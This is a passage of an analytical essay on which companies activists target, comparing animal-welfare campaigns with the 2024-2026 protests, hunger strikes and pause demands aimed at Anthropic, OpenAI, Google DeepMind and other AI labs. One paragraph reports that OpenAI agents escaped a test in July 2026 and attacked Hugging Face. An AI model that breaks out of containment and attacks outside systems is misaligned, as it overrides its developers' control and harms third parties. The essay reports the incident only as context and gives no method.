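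In Our Hen House's *Interview with Wayne Hsiung* (2014), Hsiung argued that a boycott of Chipotle would be pointless because, by his calculation, the chain would lose less than 0.05 per cent of its sales if every vegan in the world stayed away. But he said it cared a great deal about its image and was growing faster than any other chain in the country. Burns (2015), in *Why Target Whole Foods*, gave the grocer's size and its plan to quadruple its stores as reasons. Burns also complained that Whole Foods was buying the animal movement, and pointed out that its chief executive, John Mackey, sat on the board of the Humane Society and that the company provided almost 95 per cent of the budget of the body that set its welfare standards.

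Many vegans disagreed. Bruce Friedrich, a prominent animal activist, supported the group's nonviolent protests but asked why it would target the company that did the most to promote veganism. *Whole Foods Promotes Veganism* (Wong 2016) replied that Whole Foods sold veganism as a fashionable product, which encouraged people to shop differently instead of speaking up for animals. This answers Friedrich only if shopping differently makes people less likely to speak up. Someone who starts by buying tofu may be more likely to join a protest later, and neither side offered evidence on this. In *Bars and Bricks* (Pashut 2015), a member recalls at first thinking Whole Foods was a bad target, for the same reason as Friedrich.

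The group backed its accusations with undercover investigations. Activists climbed a fence at Petaluma Farms, a California egg producer that supplied Whole Foods, and filmed the hens. The New York Times article *Animal Rights Group's Video of Hens Raises Questions* said such videos can mystify or even mislead consumers who don't know what each welfare label requires. *Playing chicken*, from the trade publication New Hope Network, warned readers not to judge Whole Foods by the film. Fortune (2015) reports that in November 2015 the group accused one of the grocer's turkey suppliers of keeping thousands of birds in dark, filthy sheds.

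Hsiung's first aim was to build a network of activists, and by that measure the campaign did well. By September 2014 the group had organisers in 50 cities in 16 countries, but those in about half of the cities were not focusing on Chipotle. The organiser in Chennai, India, which had no Chipotle, had protested at Burger King and KFC. If people joined just as readily to picket ordinary burger chains, the group may not have needed to target a humane brand to recruit them, though doing so made its message more pointed.

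Burns had also predicted that pressure would lead Whole Foods to offer more vegan food and perhaps raise its welfare standards. The company's best-documented response was a restraining order, which it obtained in 2018 after years of protests at its Berkeley store and days before the group planned a week of action there. According to Fortune (2018), the order kept protesters out of the car park, so they sang and drummed on the pavement.

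Baron and Diermeier's hold-up problem implies that other companies might also have seen what happened to Whole Foods and decided not to improve. If this happened over eggs, the effect was too small to stop the wave of pledges. Nearly 200 companies followed McDonald's in 2015 and 2016, while Direct Action Everywhere was picketing Whole Foods. They may have paid more attention to the groups threatening them than to the one picketing a competitor, or they may have thought that promising only to change their eggs would never make them look virtuous enough to attract such protests.

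## Campaigns aimed at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Some people who now pressure AI companies learned how from the animal campaigns. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, ran its first corporate campaign in 2024 against Cognition, a start-up that makes Devin, an AI agent that writes software. An organiser with a background in animal advocacy said the group chose Cognition because it made high-risk systems, was far behind on safety, and was small enough that it couldn't ignore a campaign.

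The organiser said animal groups had started by persuading local restaurants to stop serving foie gras and had gradually moved up to targeting McDonald's over its eggs. The Midas Project wanted to build support and a reputation in the same way before targeting the companies that train the most powerful models. It hoped to do so faster than the animal groups had, because there was less time.

A sceptic asked why a group worried about the most dangerous AI would begin with Cognition, which, as far as the sceptic knew, did not train large models. Cognition built its product on other companies' models, and firms like that tend to be bought by a bigger one or fade away. The organiser largely agreed about which companies mattered more but said the obstacle was money and staff.

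The foie gras comparison also has a weakness. Restaurants that give up the same ingredient face similar costs, so when one chain promises to do so, the others learn that they could afford it. OpenAI would learn much less from a safety policy at Cognition. Cognition was a customer of the large labs, so activists could have used it to press them, as the Rainforest Action Network used Kinko's against Boise Cascade, but the organiser did not give that as a reason. It is unclear whether Cognition changed anything in response.

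### OpenAI's doors and DeepMind's promises

Stop AI, a civil resistance group, targeted the best-known AI company, OpenAI. In February 2025, members of the group sat down in front of OpenAI's doors in San Francisco, and police arrested three of them for trespassing. They wanted the company shut down and a permanent government ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. According to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*, they argued that nobody could prove a system smarter than people would stay safe. OpenAI had not commented when the report appeared.

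No company will agree to close in return for praise or to avoid a sit-in. Whatever Stop AI thought of OpenAI, its demand that the company close made OpenAI a recalcitrant firm. The sit-in could win attention and recruits but was unlikely to win a concession.

PauseAI, which forbids its members to do anything illegal, asked for much less when it campaigned against Google DeepMind later that year. It accused the company of breaking voluntary commitments on model testing, which Google had signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing its safety results. Google said it was keeping its public commitments. In Yaziji and Doh's terms this was a watchdog campaign, which holds a firm to standards it has already accepted. PauseAI picked its target because of this specific alleged breach, and a volunteer with the group has said that the organisers considered how DeepMind's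 staff would feel about the campaign.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI's founder, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. He was due to stand trial that month for chaining shut OpenAI's doors, according to *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025). On the first day he delivered a letter asking Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing frontier AI and to do everything in his power to stop the AI race.

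Reichstadter spoke of an emergency in his public statement but did not explain why he had chosen Anthropic. Sympathisers gave reasons, including the practical one that OpenAI, after Stop AI's earlier protests, would probably have had him removed sooner.

A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher from France, began a strike outside Google DeepMind in London. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that he would release no more frontier models if the other frontier labs also stopped. Trazzi thought that if enough chief executives said this in public, a coordinated pause would follow. Most of the later marches adopted this demand for a conditional pause.

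Trazzi had been to a small PauseAI protest and thought it too easy to ignore. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he said that activists put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". He fasted for about a week. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025), he stopped on the advice of two doctors after fainting, while another striker, Denys Sheremet, carried on outside DeepMind. Reichstadter ended his fast after 30 days, and neither company stopped developing its models.

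The two demands would have required very different sacrifices from the companies. If Anthropic had done what Reichstadter asked, it would have lost ground to every rival that carried on. A company that promises to stop only if its rivals do gives up almost nothing until they stop. In January 2026 a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause, and he replied, "I think so," according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). Trazzi's new group, Stop The AI Race (2026), announced that "Public pressure works".

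That is a generous reading. Hassabis stated a view but promised nothing, and he said that international coordination was one of the main obstacles. The group's own announcement also quotes Amodei telling an audience at Davos that if coordination were possible he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause. By Thubron's account, the hunger striker Amodei had faced wanted him to stop altogether. If Amodei reached much the same position as Hassabis without anyone fasting for it, Hassabis might have reached it without a hunger strike too.

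### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic had promised something close to what Reichstadter wanted. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models grow more powerful, included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

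The clearest change in company policy in the months after the hunger strikes went against what the strikers wanted, but the strikes probably did not cause it. Anthropic's new condition concerns competitors, which make a pause expensive and would have worried the company even without the protest.

The change did give the protesters a grievance. *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (Trazzi, 2026) reports that the next march came after Anthropic had dropped its commitment. In London, more than 300 people marched in February from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta and asked chief executives to publicly support a pause, according to Yeni Safak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

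### Three marches in San Francisco

Stop the AI Race's only demand is that every major lab's chief executive publicly commit to stop developing frontier models if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. Independent auditors would check that the labs comply.

A group that makes this demand has little reason to choose one target, because the promise only takes effect once every company has made it. The marchers therefore walked from one company to the next. PauseAI's American branch defends the same approach on moral grounds. Felix de Simone, its organising director, complained to Transformer that some people in AI safety still see certain companies as "good guys" although all of them are in the same race.

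Geography partly determined which offices protesters visited. The March announcement promised a march to every major lab in San Francisco, which left out Meta. Protesters in London could walk from OpenAI's office to Meta's. Similarly, Jeff Ballinger targeted Nike partly because he was already in Indonesia.

The first march, on 21 March, began at Anthropic. The speakers Trazzi announced included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and David Krueger of Evitable, a non-profit that warns the public about them. Futurism reported that former technology workers and members of PauseAI and QuitGPT also took part.

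QuitGPT is a boycott that asks people to give up ChatGPT, so it can hurt only OpenAI. Someone who stops using ChatGPT can switch to Claude or Gemini within minutes, which helps if the aim is to punish OpenAI or reward a rival that behaves better. The boycott can slow the industry only if OpenAI responds to losing customers by agreeing to a demand that its competitors then have to match.

By the second march, on 11 July, the coalition had grown to 13 groups and its message had become more mixed. The writer Scott Alexander estimated that half the participants came from the AI safety movement and half from groups that oppose data centres and the like. Marchers carried placards against low-quality AI content as well as extinction, and spoke of rents and lost jobs. According to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, the organisers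 wanted a pause in which existing systems could stay in use, but companies would stop training larger ones and their researchers would move to narrower applications and to safety.

Trazzi led chants against Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The Rainforest Action Network also attacked chief executives personally in its campaign against Citigroup, but this is an odd tactic when the campaign needs a voluntary promise from Amodei and Altman. Trazzi told the crowd that "they can't stop the race, unless other people stop", which is the argument for a conditional promise. Before the march, he had written that a chief executive's stated expectation is not a commitment. Financial Express reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had responded directly to the group.

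The march of 17 September had a different target, the city government. In the previous week Amodei and Altman had both called for government intervention to control the pace of AI, but the federal government had not acted. Trazzi's group gave two days' notice and marched from OpenAI to Anthropic to City Hall, where it asked the mayor, Daniel Lurie, and the Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city. It also called on employees of the two companies to resign and press for international limits, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*. The route passed Dreamforce, a technology conference where Amodei and Altman were speakers. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted far fewer marchers than had turned out in July.

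| March, 2026 | Route | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Nearly 200 (Futurism) |
| 11 July | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Over 200 (Hindustan Times); about 400 (Financial Express) |
| 17 September | OpenAI, Anthropic, City Hall | About two dozen (Torrez); "dozens" (Africanews) |

The March figure is the same as the one Trazzi posted himself, so it may not be an independent count. The lower July figure comes from the San Francisco Chronicle, and Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, says only that there were hundreds. The crowd doubled between March and July on the most generous estimates and hardly grew on the least generous. The September crowd was clearly much smaller, though it gathered at nine on a Thursday morning and the earlier marches were on Saturdays.

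### The share listing

In October, activists rallied outside OpenAI as part of a nationwide protest that asked Congress for a freeze on rapid AI development, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). As in September, they protested at a company but addressed their demand to politicians. This makes sense if the activists think no company will stop while its rivals continue. Ford's preference for a single national fuel economy rule suggests that some companies would rather be bound by a law than make a voluntary promise.

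Protesters targeted Anthropic in November because it was about to sell shares to the public. On 17 November, Stop AI members sang outside its headquarters. The company did not immediately reply to KALW for its report *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026). On 19 November, the day trading began, two protests took place at the headquarters. The first opposed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. At the second, Stop AI members blocked the entrance and police arrested about four people.

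KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) put the crowd at over 100. The Guardian counted about three dozen people by 11 a.m., according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*. Both figures could be right if more people arrived for the later events.

One protester was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the leaders of AI companies of gambling with people's lives. He wanted Anthropic to lobby governments and work with other companies for a complete ban on recursive self-improvement. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*, he said he chose Anthropic because it was among the few companies that might achieve recursive self-improvement by 2027. By that reasoning, Anthropic was a target because of what it could soon build, regardless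 of its safety record.

The protesters could also cite Anthropic's own statements. In its prospectus, the company accepted that letting AI systems design the next generation without supervision would not be safe. According to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026), it had also disclosed that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against recursive self-improvement. The disclosure also angered prominent supporters of faster AI development, who published a statement accusing Anthropic of being disingenuous about safety.

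About 30 people protested outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York, mostly over money and power. Stop Funding Billionaires, which helped organise the protest, warned that pension funds would end up holding AI companies' shares when the bubble burst, according to Common Dreams' *'Stop the Tech Oligarchs'*. The protesters asked for a freeze on reckless development and no bailout.

The campaign could be a first step towards a market campaign against AI companies' investors, although investors showed no sign of concern. Anthropic raised about $81 billion, and its value briefly reached $2 trillion. A listing gives activists a new tool, because shareholders can file resolutions, but it may also make the company harder to influence. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, worried that public ownership would add to the pressure on Anthropic to stay ahead.

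### A third hunger strike

Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November. He was still there on 2 December, his tenth day, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026). A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four days. Callender reasoned that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for more than 40 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*.

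Callender published eight conditions and said that meeting any one of them would end the strike. Anthropic had the power to meet only two. One was to stop all AI research and training and put at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty with China, which it will not do. The other was to put a warning on every product under the heading "AI might kill everyone". The remaining six included a ratified treaty, action by California or the federal government, and a decline in his health past limits he had set.

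Anthropic could add the warning in an afternoon, but it could not have met the earlier hunger strikers' demands so quickly. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) points out that the company had already told investors that AI could end humanity. The disadvantage for Anthropic is that customers would see the warning on Claude and not on ChatGPT. Callender intends to take the same demand to OpenAI next, following the order the Rainforest Action Network used with the banks. If OpenAI gave way, Anthropic would spend less time as the only company carrying the warning. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Davis's request for comment.

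### Whether protest moved the companies

The nearest thing to an industry concession came on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged that OpenAI would also admit evaluators.

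Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", which doesn't commit xAI to anything. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

These promises came two months after the largest San Francisco march, and they overlap with the marchers' demands. Stop the AI Race wanted independent auditors to verify a pause, and evaluators based inside the labs could do some of that work. Anthropic and OpenAI, which made the pledges, were also the companies the marchers had visited most. By September the marchers had been to each of them twice, to xAI once and never to Meta in San Francisco.

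But the marchers had chosen companies that were nearby, and Anthropic was already inclined to talk about safety, so visits and pledges would be linked even if the marches had no effect. The companies also did not give the marchers what they had asked for, since neither pledge on evaluators commits a company to stop if the others do.

A much larger event also began on the day of the march. Between 11 and 13 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August, its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither the marchers nor OpenAI knew about the attack when it began. By the time Amodei and Altman wrote about pacing the frontier, the industry had spent weeks discussing an AI system that had escaped its makers' control. Nobody can now separate the effect of a few hundred marchers from that of the attack, but the attack seems much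 more likely to have been the main influence.

Staff and politicians also put pressure on the companies. Coxon resigned from Anthropic shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, and in the same week Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios. After the November elections the companies could also expect tougher scrutiny from a Democratic-led Congress, as Africanews' *US* (2026) notes, but that came too late to explain the September promises.

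The order of events also weakens the case that the protests influenced the companies. Protesters marched in March after Anthropic removed its pledge and in September after the two chief executives appealed to government, and they timed the November protests for the share sale. If company announcements set off protests, the two will happen close together whether or not protests have any influence.

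Protest could still have had effects that are hard to see. A demand simple enough to put to a chief executive in an interview may draw an answer that he later finds awkward to abandon, and Hassabis's "I think so" may be an example. Protest might also influence employees, which was part of the case for sitting outside Anthropic. The evidence on this is poor. Krueger, who spoke at the November protest, doubted that it would influence Anthropic's staff much and said that some had "really drunk the Kool-Aid". 80,000 Hours (2026), a group that advises people on careers in AI safety, accused the leading labs in November of dubious firings and of new clauses that gag their staff. If that is accurate, companies were making it harder for outside pressure to work through their employees.

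By early December OpenAI had begun to act on its pledge. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI #197* that the company is allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators", which leaves open how much they will see. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which proposed legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken alone. On the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree to limit how intelligent their systems become relative to people. Both dates come from *We Did Warn You* (therandomarchivist, 2026), a satirical blog post. It also cites an October Washington Post report that found little evidence that the executives' earlier calls had led to an industry-wide slowdown. No chief executive seems to have made the plain conditional commitment that Trazzi first asked Hassabis for in September 2025.

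## Does the reasoning justify targeting the safety-focused AI lab?

The sympathiser who defended the hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025 admitted that, at first glance, protesting outside the most reckless company would make more sense. The argument for choosing Anthropic was based on how the company would react.

### The case for starting with Anthropic

Anthropic had staff who cared about safety, managers who might agree to meet a striker, and a chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had repeatedly said he had done more to warn the public than the head of any other lab. The sympathiser thought that if security guards removed the striker, Anthropic's employees would argue about it more than OpenAI's would, and believed that employees had influenced the company before. In 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, the main pressure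 on the company seemed to come from its safety-conscious staff and from Amazon, one of its biggest investors.

The sympathiser also expected one strike to lead to others outside other labs. Within days, Michaël Trazzi began his fast outside Google DeepMind, though a strike outside any lab might have attracted imitators. A meeting with Anthropic's managers does not seem to have happened. Sympathetic employees did talk to the strikers in London, so Anthropic was not the only company whose staff would listen.

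Other people who fear advanced AI thought the hunger strike was a mistake. They argued that such a strike works when the target will either give in or look like a villain for refusing, and they expected neither at Anthropic. Anthropic was also not the most famous company the strikers could have targeted, which made it a poor choice for publicity.

Felix de Simone of PauseAI, who began his career in environmental policy, sees no "good guys" among the labs. He told Transformer that the climate movement learned decades ago not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. Some critics apply this lesson to Anthropic's history. Amodei and several colleagues helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that drew other companies into the race, before they left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

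If de Simone is right, Anthropic doesn't deserve to be spared, but that isn't a reason to target it first. His view supports singling out Anthropic only if the campaign aims to discredit the idea that a careful company can build dangerous AI safely. Direct Action Everywhere chose Whole Foods for a similar reason.

### Where the five companies stand

The most detailed outside assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table gives the grades of the five companies that activists discuss most often, next to rough placings on three other scales.

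| Company | Safety grade and rank of nine | What it has agreed to | Market position | Exposure to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66), 1st | Outside evaluators; a delay of at least six weeks to its next large model | Record share sale in November | Moderate: Claude |
| OpenAI | C (2.28), 2nd | Outside evaluators, after Anthropic | Among the leaders; best-known chatbot | High: ChatGPT |
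| Google DeepMind | C (2.01), 3rd | Support in principle for a collective pause | Among the leaders; part of Alphabet | High, mostly through Google's other products |
| Meta | D+, 4th | Little beyond the White House accord | Behind the leaders in AI; very large in advertising | High, mostly through social networks |
| xAI | F (0.65), 7th | Little beyond the White House accord | Behind the leaders | Moderate: Grok and the social network X |

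The scores for the top three come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Meta's grade from a Korean newspaper article, *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (Min, 2026), and xAI's score from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Anthropic is 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI, while Google DeepMind is 1.36 ahead of xAI. Based on the index, activists therefore have good reason to call xAI a laggard, but weaker reason to treat OpenAI as much worse than Anthropic. The companies differ even less on the danger that most worries the hunger strikers. No company scored above C- for its plans to prevent AI from escaping human control or causing extinction, and most got a D or worse.

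The grades are also an imperfect measure of conduct. They cover governance and disclosure as well as technical precautions, so a company can lose marks for disclosing little. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. One of the seven graders, David Krueger, spoke at the November protest outside Anthropic. The ranking changes quickly, too. xAI was fourth in the previous edition, seven months earlier. A corporate campaign can last for years, so the company activists target as the laggard may no longer be one when it concedes.

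None of the items in the third column is strictly a concession, because no company said it was meeting a protester's demand, but they are the nearest available evidence of what each company will agree to. Anthropic has done the most. It committed to outside evaluators before its rivals did and let Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examine its internal data and interview its staff. According to *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a body to test frontier models across the industry, and other AI leaders have endorsed the idea.

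The voluntary White House accord covers all five companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each has promised to set up its own safety-monitoring team and bring in an outside auditor before the end of 2026. SpaceX took part on behalf of xAI, now called SpaceXAI.

Anthropic's market position has changed most since the first hunger strike. Its share sale in November was the largest in history, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). The sale valued the company at $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Anthropic also shows signs of leading technically. In *AI #196*, the blogger thezvi credits Claude and a human collaborator with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. He also suggests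 that SpaceX should probably give up and sell its computing power, an aside that fits xAI's place in the table.

Anthropic may now be both the careful firm and a market leader, although OpenAI probably still has the stronger public brand, since far more people have heard of ChatGPT than of Claude. In the environmental and egg campaigns, activists often had to choose between a company that would listen and one that competitors would copy. If Anthropic is both, activists face less of a trade-off. But as a market leader with public shareholders, Anthropic also has more to lose by agreeing to slow down than it did as a smaller company in 2025.

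OpenAI is the easiest of the five companies for consumers to boycott. Google and Meta have billions of users, but most of them come for search, email or social networks and would find it hard to leave over AI. A campaign could embarrass Anthropic more easily than it could organize a boycott against it.

### Whether Anthropic would agree to stop

Anthropic's willingness to let in evaluators is weak evidence that it would stop building more powerful models. Inspection takes some staff time and requires a company to give up some secrecy, but a company that paused without its rivals could lose its place in the industry.

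In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. On this issue, the safety-focused lab behaved much like its competitors. The reviewers recommended that Anthropic restore the pledge, which gives campaigners a demand the company once accepted.

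METR's review is more awkward for Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. While METR was working on the review, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the company had redacted much of the report, partly to avoid showing others how to go faster.

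At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next flagship model from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards first. Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving the models to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees as well. He promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

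This is a larger concession than letting in inspectors, and it counts against the view that Anthropic will agree only to things that require no sacrifice. But smaller-scale research is continuing, which will make up some of the lost time. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, a company moving at twice last year's speed would advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it did last year.

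Anthropic's probability of conceding depends on the demand. It seems high for inspection, moderate for a short delay that the company controls, and very low for an indefinite halt, which is what Reichstadter asked for. The Rainforest Action Network made a similar misjudgement at Ford, where it asked a sympathetic chairman for more than the company could bear.

Defenders of the strike can answer that Amodei's own words make refusal damaging. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", Quartz reports. Activists can quote that next to METR's finding on speed, and experiments on corporate hypocrisy suggest that people judge a lapse more harshly when they have heard the promise first. Amodei also answers critics. When people accused Anthropic in November of planning to hand power over to AI systems, he replied at length on Twitter, according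 to thezvi. Few chief executives would do that, but replying to critics is much less than conceding to them.

These advantages have shrunk since 2025, because other companies now have worried staff and chief executives on record. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter in July asking the government for tools to slow AI if necessary. The combined total doesn't show how many came from each company. But *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a copy of an Axios article, reports that many employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned in November that something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. Activists can now find a divided workforce and a chief executive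 to quote at OpenAI too.

### Whether rivals would follow

On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier, the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). When he published the second on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders issued their own proposal within hours, and on the same day Hassabis supported the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. No other company's announcements seem to have drawn such quick replies, which is the best evidence that a concession from Anthropic would spread.

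Rivals mostly offered verbal agreement. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds in its headline that putting the agreement into practice is harder. Eleven weeks after the first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. The only specific measure a rival adopted from Anthropic was the promise to admit evaluators, which is easy to make and lets each company decide how much the evaluators see.

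The other labs may also have replied quickly because they were already worried. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed the whole industry, and Siegler wrote in August, before Amodei's essay, that the frontier already seemed "sort of paused" without any formal agreement. If so, Amodei may only have spoken first. In July, other leaders had backed Hassabis's proposal for a testing body, so Anthropic isn't the only company whose ideas its rivals take up.

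Retreats from safety commitments may spread too. Min reports that the Future of Life Institute feared weaker pause pledges would push other companies to lower their standards. If rivals watch Anthropic as closely as its defenders say, activists have a strong reason to stop it from going back on its promises, perhaps stronger than their reason to seek new ones.

Briscoe and Safford's study of same-sex partner benefits suggests another difficulty, which is that companies known for resisting activists are more persuasive when they give way. Opponents can dismiss Anthropic's support for regulation as self-interest. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford and start-ups can't. The same rules would be harder to dismiss if Meta or xAI had asked for them.

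### Where the work would go

When a careful lab gives something up, a less careful one may take it over. In the clearest example so far, the Pentagon banned Anthropic after disagreements over AI safety, according to NDTV. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reports that OpenAI struck a deal with the Pentagon while Anthropic was under government restrictions. Nobody has shown that OpenAI received the work Anthropic lost, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic's military engagements too. But the episode shows how quickly a competitor can be available when a lab holds to its limits.

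In Abito, Diermeier and Besanko's model, the choice of target depends on how closely the two firms compete. Activists do better to press the firm inclined to do less when competition is close, and the firm inclined to do more when customers don't readily switch. Chatbot users can switch easily, so under the model, activists in that market would do better to press the laggard. A business that has built its software around one company's AI model would find it harder to move. The labs probably compete closely enough for displacement to matter, but nobody seems to have measured how closely.

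The September marchers' call for employees to resign could weaken pressure from inside the company. If the most worried employees leave, they can speak freely, as Jacob Coxon did after he left Anthropic. But the people who remain will on average be less worried, so a later hunger striker will find fewer allies inside.

Investors and suppliers of computing power may have even more influence over where the work goes. Critics of the labs' promises argue that frontier models cost so much to build that only profit-seeking companies can stay in the business. If one lab holds back, its investors and suppliers can turn to another. On this view, a careful lab cannot slow down much for long, whatever its managers believe.

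Trazzi's conditional pause is the best reply to all of this, because a lab that makes the promise keeps its customers, staff and chips until the others have agreed. Stop The AI Race quotes Amodei as arguing that he can't slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" are building the same technology at a similar pace. The demand addresses that by also covering labs in China.

When Trazzi first put the demand to Google DeepMind, a critic objected that it would change nothing, because the other companies would never all stop unless a government told them to. The critic suggested urging the labs to ask the government instead. A defender replied that the demand was meant to be easy to accept, since DeepMind could agree at almost no risk and the protesters would win a lot of publicity.

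Both were partly right. A promise that depends on an unlikely condition is easy to make and achieves little by itself. But each lab's main excuse for continuing is that the others won't stop, and matching promises from all of them would remove it. The critic's alternative has turned out to be easier to get. Amodei now says that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and he proposes requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

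It is odd, then, that no chief executive has made the conditional promise in plain words. One possible reason is that such a promise is easy to make but hard to live with once someone tries to enforce it. If the other labs seemed to have stopped, the company would have to argue in public about whether they had done so credibly, and it would be held to its own words. Companies that have watched Anthropic answer for its old pause pledge may prefer not to make a similar one.

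### What the other labs might learn

Baron and Diermeier's hold-up problem applies fairly strongly here, because protests outside the lab that promised most give the others a reason to promise less. Anthropic came first in the index and has had two hunger strikes, several marches and a blocked entrance. xAI drew no praise from the index's reviewers and did not answer their survey, and protesters visited its office once in 2026.

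The companies have become warier of promises, since four of them weakened their pause pledges. But competition explains that at least as well as protest does, because a rival with a better model matters much more to a lab than a few hundred marchers. Labs also benefit from promising to be careful, because it helps them recruit researchers worried about safety and may win over governments and business customers.

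Campaigners can reduce the risk by saying why they chose a company. Coxon picked Anthropic because he thought it was one of the few companies that might soon build AI that can improve itself. A lab can avoid that kind of campaign only by staying away from the dangerous technology, not by deleting its safety policy. Reichstadter's sympathisers chose Anthropic for its concern about safety, so the natural way for a lab to avoid their attention is to appear unconcerned.

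Activists could also give credit for real changes, as the egg campaigners did when they thanked companies for small steps. They would lose little by praising the six-week delay and asking OpenAI to match it. Groups that regard all the labs as equally guilty will find this hard.

### A comparison with invented numbers

The value of choosing a target is roughly the chance that it concedes multiplied by the net effect of the concession. The net effect is the direct gain at the target, plus the gain at rivals that copy it (spread), minus the harm from work that moves to less careful firms (displacement). The figures below are invented, and their units are arbitrary.

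| Target | Chance of conceding | Direct gain | Spread | Displacement | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lab | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Laggard | 0.05 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Careful lab, if no rival follows and more work moves | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Careful lab, asked for a conditional pause | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |

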